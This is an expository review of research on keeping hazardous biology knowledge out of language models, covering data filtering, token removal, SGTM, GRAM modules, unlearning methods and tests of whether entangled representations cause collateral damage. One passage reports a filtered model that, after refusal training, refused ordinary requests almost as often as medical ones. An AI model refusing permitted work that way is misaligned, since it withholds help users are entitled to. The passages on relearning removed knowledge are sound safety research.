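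The slight loss in biology is a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss from not knowing medicine. It probably also includes some avoidable loss, because the classifier must have dropped some tokens that were about biology and not medicine.

On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation, because computation in this kind of training grows with roughly the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. The difference between the two filters is too large for this to matter much.

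A small model may write nonsense about a subject simply because it never learned the subject, so successful unlearning could produce nonsense too. When Rathi and Radford asked filtered models common health questions, some answers were fluent and false, but others were barely coherent. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and ended by repeating the word "bacteria". Researchers usually treat such repetition as a sign that an unlearning method has damaged the model, but these models had never undergone unlearning.

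Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse requests. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. The researchers suggest that the token-removal model only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer would have trouble training such a model to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

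### A number for the unavoidable loss

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the loss in neighbouring subjects more precisely. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used its topic labels to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only these articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text.

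A change in loss is hard to interpret, so the researchers converted it into a compute penalty. A 7% penalty means the unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 7% less computation.

With the weak filter, the penalty was 7% in medicine, chemistry and environment, even though the model was trained on all the articles on those subjects. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much these subjects depend on biology. The researchers note that a perfect filter would probably cause a larger penalty, because plenty of biology remains in the medicine articles.

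On general subjects such as history and geography, the weak filter produced a gain of 10%. The researchers attribute this to the extra training on the remaining text, but replacing 3.7% of the text should add only about 4% more. Perhaps a model learns history better when it has no biology to learn, or the conversion into computation may be accurate only to within several points, in which case the 7% is just as uncertain.

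### Selective Gradient Masking

Filtering fails when the labels are wrong, because the model learns from every hazardous text that the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 partly to deal with this problem. It controls which weights each training example may update, so that chosen knowledge collects in removable parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), and used it to remove biology from their Wikipedia model:

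1. Before training, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 heads in its attention component.
2. When an article had the biology label, the whole network made the predictions and the program computed a gradient for every weight. It then set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights changed.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off while the network made its predictions. The rest of the network had to learn to work without them.
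4. The remaining articles counted as unlabelled, and the model trained on them in the ordinary way, updating all its weights.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The zeroed gradients keep labelled biology text from changing the shared weights. Switching off the reserved weights during some of the training is just as important for limiting side effects. Otherwise the model might come to use those weights for history and grammar, and deleting them would damage both.

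The table gives the compute penalties for the three approaches. Negative numbers are gains.

| | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to remove) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, leaving the model about as good at biology as the unfiltered model was after 1% of its training. The paper gives the penalty on general subjects as 5% in one place and 6% in another. A 6% penalty would be expensive at the scale of a leading model, but it is small compared with the damage that many unlearning methods do.

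The 38% penalty in neighbouring subjects is much larger. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers a better trade-off than filtering, because it had a higher loss on biology than the filtered models at any given loss on those subjects. But they are comparing the finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training. The finished weak-filter model was far better than the SGTM model at medicine, chemistry and environment, and had only slightly more knowledge of biology, so a hospital would probably prefer it.

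Some of the 38% penalty may come from losing biology that the developer wanted to remove. Medical articles were mostly unlabelled, and the biology in them could have collected in the reserved part and been removed with it. The penalty doesn't distinguish this from a loss of medical knowledge unrelated to biology. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they repeated the experiment with military topics as the target, so the pattern isn't limited to biology.

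The removal seems to do more than suppress the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured how much additional training text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's knowledge of biology. A model altered with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for both SGTM and the strict filter. But the SGTM model relearned faster than the weak-filter model at first, so it may have retained some biology knowledge in a hidden form.

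### Why mislabelled text collects in the reserved part

SGTM lets the shared weights learn from any biology text that lacks a label. Even so, most of what the model learns from this text seems to end up in the reserved part, rather than spreading through the network as it would in ordinary training.

This is probably because training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the neuron that feeds into it. Suppose a layer has one reserved neuron and 63 ordinary ones, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia model. The reserved neuron has already learned from labelled articles to respond to viruses. On an unlabelled article about a virus, its activation is therefore 2, while each ordinary neuron's is 0.1. If the error signal is 0.1 and the step size is 1, the reserved neuron's outgoing weight changes by 0.2 and each ordinary neuron's by 0.01.

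Each neuron's effect on the prediction is the change in its weight times its activation. That is 0.4 for the reserved neuron and 0.001 for each ordinary one, or 0.063 for all 63 together. The reserved neuron therefore accounts for 86% of what the model has just learned. It will also respond more usefully to the next article about a virus, so the process reinforces itself. Researchers call this absorption.

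Shilov and colleagues tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the shared weights. With filtering, all of it would have leaked. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

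Spanish and English use mostly different words, so reserved neurons can specialize easily. But papers on dangerous viruses and lectures on vaccines share most of their vocabulary, so unlabelled text might leak more, or the reserved part might absorb the vaccine lectures too. The researchers also chose at random which labels to hide, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and reserved neurons trained on typical documents may not respond to those either.

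The direct evidence for the mechanism is mixed. When the researchers measured gradients without any masking, Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did, as the explanation predicts. But the two languages changed the shared weights by similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size, but leave that to later work.

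### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

SGTM sets aside part of a network for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects with Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). For each subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer. Their main model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code (the programming language Lisp). A developer can delete any combination of the four, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it.

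When the training text is about virology, the shared network and the virology module make the prediction together. The text always updates the module, but it updates the shared weights only some of the time. When the text is general, the shared network usually works alone, but training occasionally switches on a random module too, so that the model's general abilities don't depend on which modules are present.

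Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns about virology. In the main experiment, they were frozen for only about half of the virology text. GRAM therefore doesn't completely keep virology out of the general weights, and much of its success may depend on the module learning most of the virology when it and the general weights are trained together.

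Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on children's stories with labelled topics. They measured performance as a compute ratio, where 1 means as good as a model trained on everything and 0.5 means as good as that model was halfway through its training. With a topic's module removed, GRAM scored 0.77 on that topic, compared with 0.78 for models that had never read stories about it. Both scores are high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

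Deleting the module removed GRAM's knowledge of aliens but left its writing fluent. Given an opening in which a boy hears a whirring noise outside his home before dawn, GRAM continued with a small alien when it had the module and with tiny robots in the fields when it did not. The two stories are equally coherent.

They then trained a GRAM model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four specialized subjects. They compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM scored about the same as the filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed, using a fifth of the total training compute.

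GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels and then tried to remove all four subjects. On the removed subjects, where a lower score means more thorough removal, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99.

The same test gives another estimate of the unavoidable loss. A model trained with perfect labels, and so on none of the four subjects, scored 0.92 on general text. Leaving out 1% of the training text seems to have hurt that score as much as shortening the training by 8%. Roland and colleagues think the missing subjects help with general text, which is plausible because that text included scientific papers and code. In the experiment with 800 million weights, the five filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text,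 but four of them had kept one of the subjects.

### A gap that widens with size

To see whether these results depend on model size, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They increased the training data in step with model size and kept the four specialized subjects at 1% of the general data. At each size, they compared the GRAM model with a model trained on everything and a filtered model that kept only virology.

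The filtered model fell further behind the full-data model on the removed subjects as model size increased, but it stayed close on general text and virology at every size. GRAM behaved like the filtered model in both respects. Rathi and Radford had already found the same widening gap for medicine.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns things that help with any text, such as grammar and common words. It can learn these from general text, so it does only slightly worse on nuclear physics if it is never trained on the subject. A large model has already learned the common patterns and improves by learning facts specific to each subject, which general text doesn't supply.

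The gap is relative to a full-data model of the same size. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects. A large filtered model could therefore be better at virology than a small unfiltered one, so the widening gap doesn't mean that filtering makes large models safer than small ones.

The evidence is also weaker at the largest model size, where the researchers trained each model only once. The largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined training batches at that size, and their graph includes a guess at the correct value.

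### Which knowledge depends on which

These results suggest that specialized knowledge depends on general knowledge much more than the reverse. Filtered models lacked knowledge of virology or medicine but were nearly as good as full-data models at everything remote from those subjects. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and taught it each specialized subject through a low-rank adapter, the kind of small addition to the weights that ELM uses. This worked about as well as GRAM, so a small addition was enough to teach virology to a model already trained without it.

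An older design called DEMix gives each subject its own sub-network of equal size, with no large sub-network shared by all subjects. On the children's stories, it scored 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.95 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think DEMix scored low because each sub-network had to learn basic English for itself from a small share of the text.

If the dependence runs mainly one way, removing virology need not harm a model's knowledge of law or history. Gradient difference and TAR did damage at every distance from hazardous biology, and much of it would then come from the methods themselves rather than from other subjects needing the missing facts. Medicine is different because it depends on biology, as the 7% penalty under the weak filter indicates.

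Separating knowledge during training also has drawbacks. Using the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the specialized topics could update the shared weights. The table gives compute ratios for the two extremes.

| Specialized text that updates the shared weights | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

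When all the text could update the shared weights, the model improved at everything, including general stories, but deleting a module then removed much less knowledge. A model apparently learns better when different subjects can use the same weights, so ordinary training would tend to mix the subjects together. A developer who wants clean removal has to give up some of that benefit.

SGTM shows a similar pattern. The Wikipedia model was trained on every biology article, so it should have been good at biology before deletion, but its compute penalty in biology was already 85%. With looser rules that let biology text update more of the shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. The looser version also had four times as many reserved neurons, which may explain part of the improvement. GRAM is better evidence that sharing helps, because its modules stayed the same size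 throughout the comparison in the table.

### What remains untested

None of these experiments tried to separate dangerous biology from useful knowledge in the same field, which is the separation that matters most for hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine and checked biology, while Shilov and colleagues removed all of biology and checked medicine. GRAM's virology module is trained on all kinds of virology papers, so deleting it would remove what vaccine developers need along with anything dangerous. Roland and colleagues gave a single score for general text and none for the subjects closest to virology, so the average could hide a loss in immunology, as it can on MMLU.

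Separating knowledge more finely would require finer labels, which the developer would need before training. If the developer discovers only after training that a kind of knowledge is dangerous, there is no separate module for it to delete. GRAM can work with missing labels, but the developer still has to decide where the boundary lies and find enough examples on each side of it.

The models are also small. Shilov and colleagues stopped at 254 million weights, which they considered too few for a meaningful score on WMDP, so their results, like GRAM's, rest on how well the models predict text, measured as loss. A model's loss on virology papers doesn't show whether it can help with a laboratory problem, although loss usually tracks performance on real tasks. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.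 That training updates the whole network on conversations that mix many subjects and could teach the shared weights some of what the modules had held.

As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly. Viral vectors are a likely example. A paper on improving them would have to go to either the virology module or the shared network, but much of its content is useful for both dangerous and legitimate work.

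## Is shared structure the cause of the damage?

In warning about entangled abilities, Anthropic assumes that entanglement causes the side effects of removal. Much of the evidence for this is correlational. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that after unlearning, a model's answers changed most on the retain examples whose activations were closest to those of the forget set.

Shared weights are only one possible cause of that pattern. A question about influenza may depend on some of the same weights as a forget set on dangerous viruses, but the two also share a subject, a style and the word "virus". Dang and colleagues showed that a single word can be enough to disrupt an altered model. To find out whether shared structure causes the damage, researchers have to vary the amount of sharing and keep everything else the same. They can try to do this by changing the data, the unlearning method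 or the model.

### Changing the data

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, changed the data. They worked with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, and chose forget sets that were more or less mixed with the remaining images. To measure the mixing, they defined an entanglement score, which later work calls the Variance Entanglement Score (VES):

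VES = (spread of R + spread of F) / (½‖μ_R − μ‖² + ½‖μ_F − μ‖²)

R is the retain set and F is the forget set. Each image has a list of activations from the last layer before the output, and μ_R, μ_F and μ are the averages of these lists over the retain set, the forget set and all the images. The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its images from the set's average. A high score means that the two sets are spread out compared with the gap between them.

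Suppose each image has a single activation, with values of 0 and 2 for the retain images and 6 and 8 for the forget images. The averages are 1 and 7, the overall average is 4, and each set has a spread of 1. The score is (1 + 1) / (½ × 9 + ½ × 9) = 0.22. If the forget images had values of 2 and 4 instead, their average would be 3, the overall average would be 2, and the score would be 2 / 1 = 2.

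The score can mislead because it compares only averages and spreads. Retain values of −1 and 1 and forget values of −5 and 5 have the same average, so the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, although the two sets don't overlap. This matters for Zhao and colleagues' least entangled forget set, which they built from the 3,000 images farthest from the overall average in any direction. Even that set scored about 310 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, compared with about 1,612 for the most entangled set.

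They graded each unlearned model by comparing its accuracy with that of a model retrained without the forget set. The grade is the product of three numbers, one each for the forget set, the retain set and new images. Each number is 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the two models, so a perfect match scores 1. Grades fell for every method as the entanglement score rose. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for gradient difference, which the paper calls NegGrad+.

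| | Least entangled | Most entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Forget set: unlearned model | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Forget set: retrained model | 95.1% | 77.3% |
| Retain set: unlearned model | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New images: unlearned model | 82.7% | 81.4% |
| New images: retrained model | 84.0% | 83.7% |

Almost all of the fall in the grade comes from incomplete forgetting. The unlearned model kept its accuracy on the retain set in both cases, so this result provides little evidence about side effects. Damage appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 categories. Plain gradient ascent left one network with 98.9% accuracy on the retain set after removing the least entangled images, and 80.4% after removing the most entangled. In a second network, removing the forget set with intermediate entanglement did the most damage.

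The forget sets also differed in ways other than entanglement. The most entangled CIFAR-10 images were harder to recognize: a retrained model that hadn't seen the images got 95% of the least entangled right, but only 77% of the most entangled. The network had also memorized the most entangled images more heavily, and Zhao and colleagues found that memorized images are harder to unlearn with most methods. Even a model with no unlearning applied scored 0.94 on the least entangled set and 0.76 on the most entangled, because it differed more from the retrained model on the second set. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of entanglement from the effect of choosing harder images.

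### Changing the method

Other researchers kept the data the same and changed the unlearning method, as Sondej and Yang did with CIR. If a method that avoids shared directions does less damage, those directions may have caused the extra damage from the old method, but the new method usually differs in other ways too.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* includes a better test. It adds a training term that pushes the activations for forget text away from those for retain text. On a test of forgetting news articles, this term reduced one measure of entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1. The researchers also applied the reshaping without a forgetting objective, and an ordinary unlearning method then worked better on the reshaped model than on the original. This comparison comes close to changing only the model, but reshaping trains on the forget text and could have weakened the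 knowledge in it before the unlearning began.

### Changing the model

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt reported what they describe as the first direct test of whether shared structure causes the damage. They built models that differed in entanglement, then applied the same unlearning methods to all of them with the same data.

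They built the models with SGTM, the masked training method that collects biology knowledge in a reserved part of the network. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they left that part in place after training, because they wanted only the separation that masking produces.

They trained six models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They avoided scattering the masked steps through training because knowledge from biology text tends to collect in whichever weights already respond to it, so even a few masked steps would probably have produced strong separation. Biology was the forget set, and medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment were the adjacent subjects. All other articles formed the retain set.

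To check that masking had separated the subjects, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over every test passage, scaled the result to length 1 and compared the subjects in three ways:

- VES, where a lower score means more separation.
- Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarity within the two sets with similarity between them. If passages have an average similarity of 0.9 within each set and 0.5 across the sets, the squared discrepancy is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the similarity across the sets is also 0.9, it is zero.
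- Sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other. It projects both sets onto random lines, pairs the points in order along each line and averages the squared gaps. For the values 0 and 2 against 6 and 8, every gap is 6, so the result is 36.

The other two measures guard against the weakness of VES because they would detect a set that surrounds another. On all three measures, biology moved farther from both the retain set and the adjacent subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fell into two groups of three.

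Medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the retain set, although masking had treated both the same way. They moved a quarter to a third as far as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the cause is unlabeled biology in the articles on these adjacent subjects.

### Three ways to unlearn biology

They then made each model unlearn biology with RMU and with two methods that work on the loss or the weights. Weighted gradient ascent has the loss

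L(R) − λ × average of p^α × (−log p) over the forget tokens

where L(R) is the ordinary loss on the retain set, p is the probability the model gives to the true token, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Without the factor p^α, this would be gradient difference. The factor gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. With α = 0.1, the value in the experiment, it is 0.99 when p is 0.9, 0.63 when p is one in a hundred and 0.16 when p is one in a hundred million. The push therefore weakens as the model forgets.

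Weight divergence regularization has the loss

L(R) − λ × √(average of (θ − θ₀)² over all the weights)

where θ is a weight's current value and θ₀ its value before unlearning. This rewards the model for moving its weights as far as possible while still predicting the retain text. The forget text doesn't appear in the formula, so the model loses biology only because nothing in the training protects it.

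The six models predicted text with different accuracy before unlearning, so Wybitul and colleagues measured how much each model's loss rose from its own starting point. They ran every method at four to six settings, with five random seeds each, and joined the best results into a curve of retain loss against forget loss. They stopped a run soon after the model became worse at biology than one trained without biology articles, because they counted any further rise in forget loss as general damage.

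The table compares the most separated models with the ordinary one when the loss on biology text has risen by 0.4, which means perplexity on that text is about 1.5 times what it was.

| Method | Rise in retain loss for the ordinary model, relative to the most separated models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large |
| RMU | About 4 times as large |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as large |

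If the difference is entirely due to entanglement, separating biology from the rest prevented about three-quarters of the damage to the retain set under the first two methods and a little under a quarter under weight divergence regularization. That method may benefit least because it changes every weight, regardless of what the weight stores. If so, much of its damage would occur even if biology had its own weights.

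Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest pattern. It damaged the ordinary model most at every level of forgetting, and the curves fell into the same two groups as the measures of separation. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking did not follow this pattern and did about as well as the most separated models. RMU's damage to the retain set was about a hundred times smaller than that of weight divergence regularization, so its fourfold difference is between two very small losses. Under weight divergence regularization, the curves were close together and their standard errors overlapped.

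The results for medicine, chemistry and the environment matter more for removing hazardous biology, because those subjects are damaged more and none of the methods trained on them. Under weighted gradient ascent, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much as the separated group. Weight divergence regularization gave the expected order, though the error ranges overlapped, and RMU gave no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's losses were too small to distinguish the models.

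### Did masking change only entanglement?

The data and methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the differences between them. This improves on the earlier tests, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

One such property is how well the models knew biology. The fully masked model that Shilov and colleagues trained was already much weaker at biology than an ordinary one before they deleted anything. The heavily masked models here were trained the same way, so they probably started out weaker at biology too. A model may lose weakly learned knowledge more easily, regardless of how much that knowledge shares with other subjects, and a rise of 0.4 in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in every model. To check this, one could train an ordinary model on fewer biology articles,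 so that it starts with the same biology loss as a masked one, and see whether it also gets a better trade-off.

Masking gives biology its own neurons and attention heads, so it changes both where the knowledge is stored and how much it shares with other knowledge. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from editing the neurons that stored the target facts, but those neurons also served the knowledge to be kept. The masked models keep the two in separate neurons, so separate weights are a plausible reason for the improvement. This wouldn't contradict the conclusion, because separate weights are one form of low entanglement. It would mean that the activation measures are a proxy for the weight sharing that causes the damage.

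The measures could also rise without any fall in sharing. Suppose a model processes biology and history with the same neurons but adds a strong signal that marks a text as biology. The average activations for the two subjects would move apart, and an unlearning method could use the signal to disrupt biology and leave history alone. Trade-offs would improve because biology had become easier to recognize, even though the two subjects still shared the same neurons. Comparing the overlap of forget and retain gradients in the six models would help rule this out, since gradients depend on the weights each subject uses.

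Another weakness is that each level of masking has only one trained model. The five seeds repeat only the unlearning, so the error bars leave out chance differences between training runs. If masking made no difference, the three most heavily masked models would still be the best three about one time in twenty. The three methods aren't independent confirmations, because they all start from the same six models. Training several models at 0% and at 100% would show more convincingly whether masking makes a difference than adding levels in between.

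The experiment also has the same limits as the earlier work with SGTM, since its models are tiny and its target is all of biology. The result makes it likely that entanglement worsens side effects, but the factor of four may not hold for large models or a narrower target.

### Why did the base model seem not to matter?

This result appears to conflict with RippleBench, where the curve of losses around hazardous biology depended on the unlearning method and hardly at all on the base model. The likely explanation is that the RippleBench models were about equally entangled, because all had conventional training on similar text. If so, comparing them can't show whether entanglement affects the damage. This explanation is an inference, because Rinberg and colleagues reported no measure of entanglement for their models. They do suggest studying whether the similar curves reflect a shared computational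 structure.

The controlled experiment gives some support to this reading. Under weighted gradient ascent, the models trained with 0%, 20% and 40% masking had similar results, so modest differences in training had little effect on the trade-off. Conventional models from different developers may differ no more than those three did.

The method also mattered more than the model in the experiment itself. Switching from weight divergence regularization to RMU reduced the retain loss about a hundredfold, while separating the subjects reduced it at most about fourfold. A benchmark that compares eight methods on ordinary models would therefore mostly measure differences between methods, even if entanglement affected all of them.

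Calculating VES for biology and other subjects in each of the RippleBench models would test the explanation. Similar scores would support it. If the scores differed widely but the curves still matched, that would cast doubt on the importance of entanglement in large models.

### Do well-connected facts survive unlearning?

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked the related question of whether a fact that a developer wants to remove is more likely to survive if it has many connections to other facts. They released the study in October 2025 and later revised it substantially.

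They measured connections in text, without looking inside the model. For the Harry Potter books, they drew a network of 1,296 characters, places and other items, and linked items that appear in the same chapter. They drew a similar network of 1,550 items from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They then chose the most prominent items in each network as anchors and scored every prompt by the names it contains:

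score = sum over the named items of (times named × 0.85^h)

Here h is the number of links from the item to its nearest anchor. A prompt naming Harry Potter (an anchor) and a minor character two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. Adding a character one link away raises the score to 2.57. The score therefore depends heavily on how many names a prompt contains.

The experiments covered four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, each tested before and after two kinds of unlearning. One, WHP, trains the model to continue the text it should forget with generic alternatives. The other is gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps predictions close to the original model's. The table gives the range of correlations between a prompt's score and how factual the model's answer was.

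| | Correlation with factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The correlation turned negative after gradient ascent for every model and both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. WHP would leave the connections in place and mainly change what the model writes. If they are right, connections make a fact harder to remove with WHP but easier to remove with gradient ascent, which should also damage harmless facts that share the same weights. However, the correlations are weak. Even at −0.25, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

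They also trained a program to predict which answers would be factual. It reached an AUC of up to 0.834 on prompts it had not seen. AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen factual answer higher than a randomly chosen non-factual one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

That figure overstates what connections can predict. The program's inputs also included the model's size, the subject, the style of the prompt and the unlearning method. Its 28,800 answers included answers from the original models, so it could gain accuracy by predicting less recall after unlearning. When the researchers trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC fell to 0.69 and 0.65. Three other measures of connection, which correlate almost perfectly with the main score, each had an AUC of about 0.51 when used alone. This may be partly because the two unlearning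 methods have opposite effects, which cancel when the program pools them.

Shah and colleagues describe their evidence as causal because they also changed the score and measured how recall changed. They rewrote prompts to name more or fewer items and tested the same models on them. After gradient ascent, adding names lowered average recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and removing names raised it from 0.37 to 0.62. After WHP, adding names raised recall and removing them lowered it, as the correlations predict.

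But the rewriting left the connections inside the model unchanged, and it changed what the prompts said. In one example, a sentence naming four senators and their climate bill becomes "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation", which no longer identifies the senators. A prompt with more names supplies true details that the model can repeat. The language models that judged the answers were asked how much of each answer was factual, and the printed instructions don't include the prompt, so a repeated detail could count as recall.

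Repetition can't explain why extra names reduced recall after gradient ascent, but a trigger could. Unlearning may have taught the model to break down at names from the forget set, as Dang and colleagues found with virus names. A prompt with more of those names would then disrupt it more, whether or not the facts shared weights. The highly connected prompts also started with higher recall after gradient ascent than the poorly connected ones (0.37 against 0.13), although the negative correlation predicts the reverse.

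The rewriting is good evidence that the wording of a prompt affects an altered model's answers. To test whether connections between facts also affect its answers, researchers could train models on invented facts, vary how often the training text mentions those facts together, and ask every model the same questions after unlearning.
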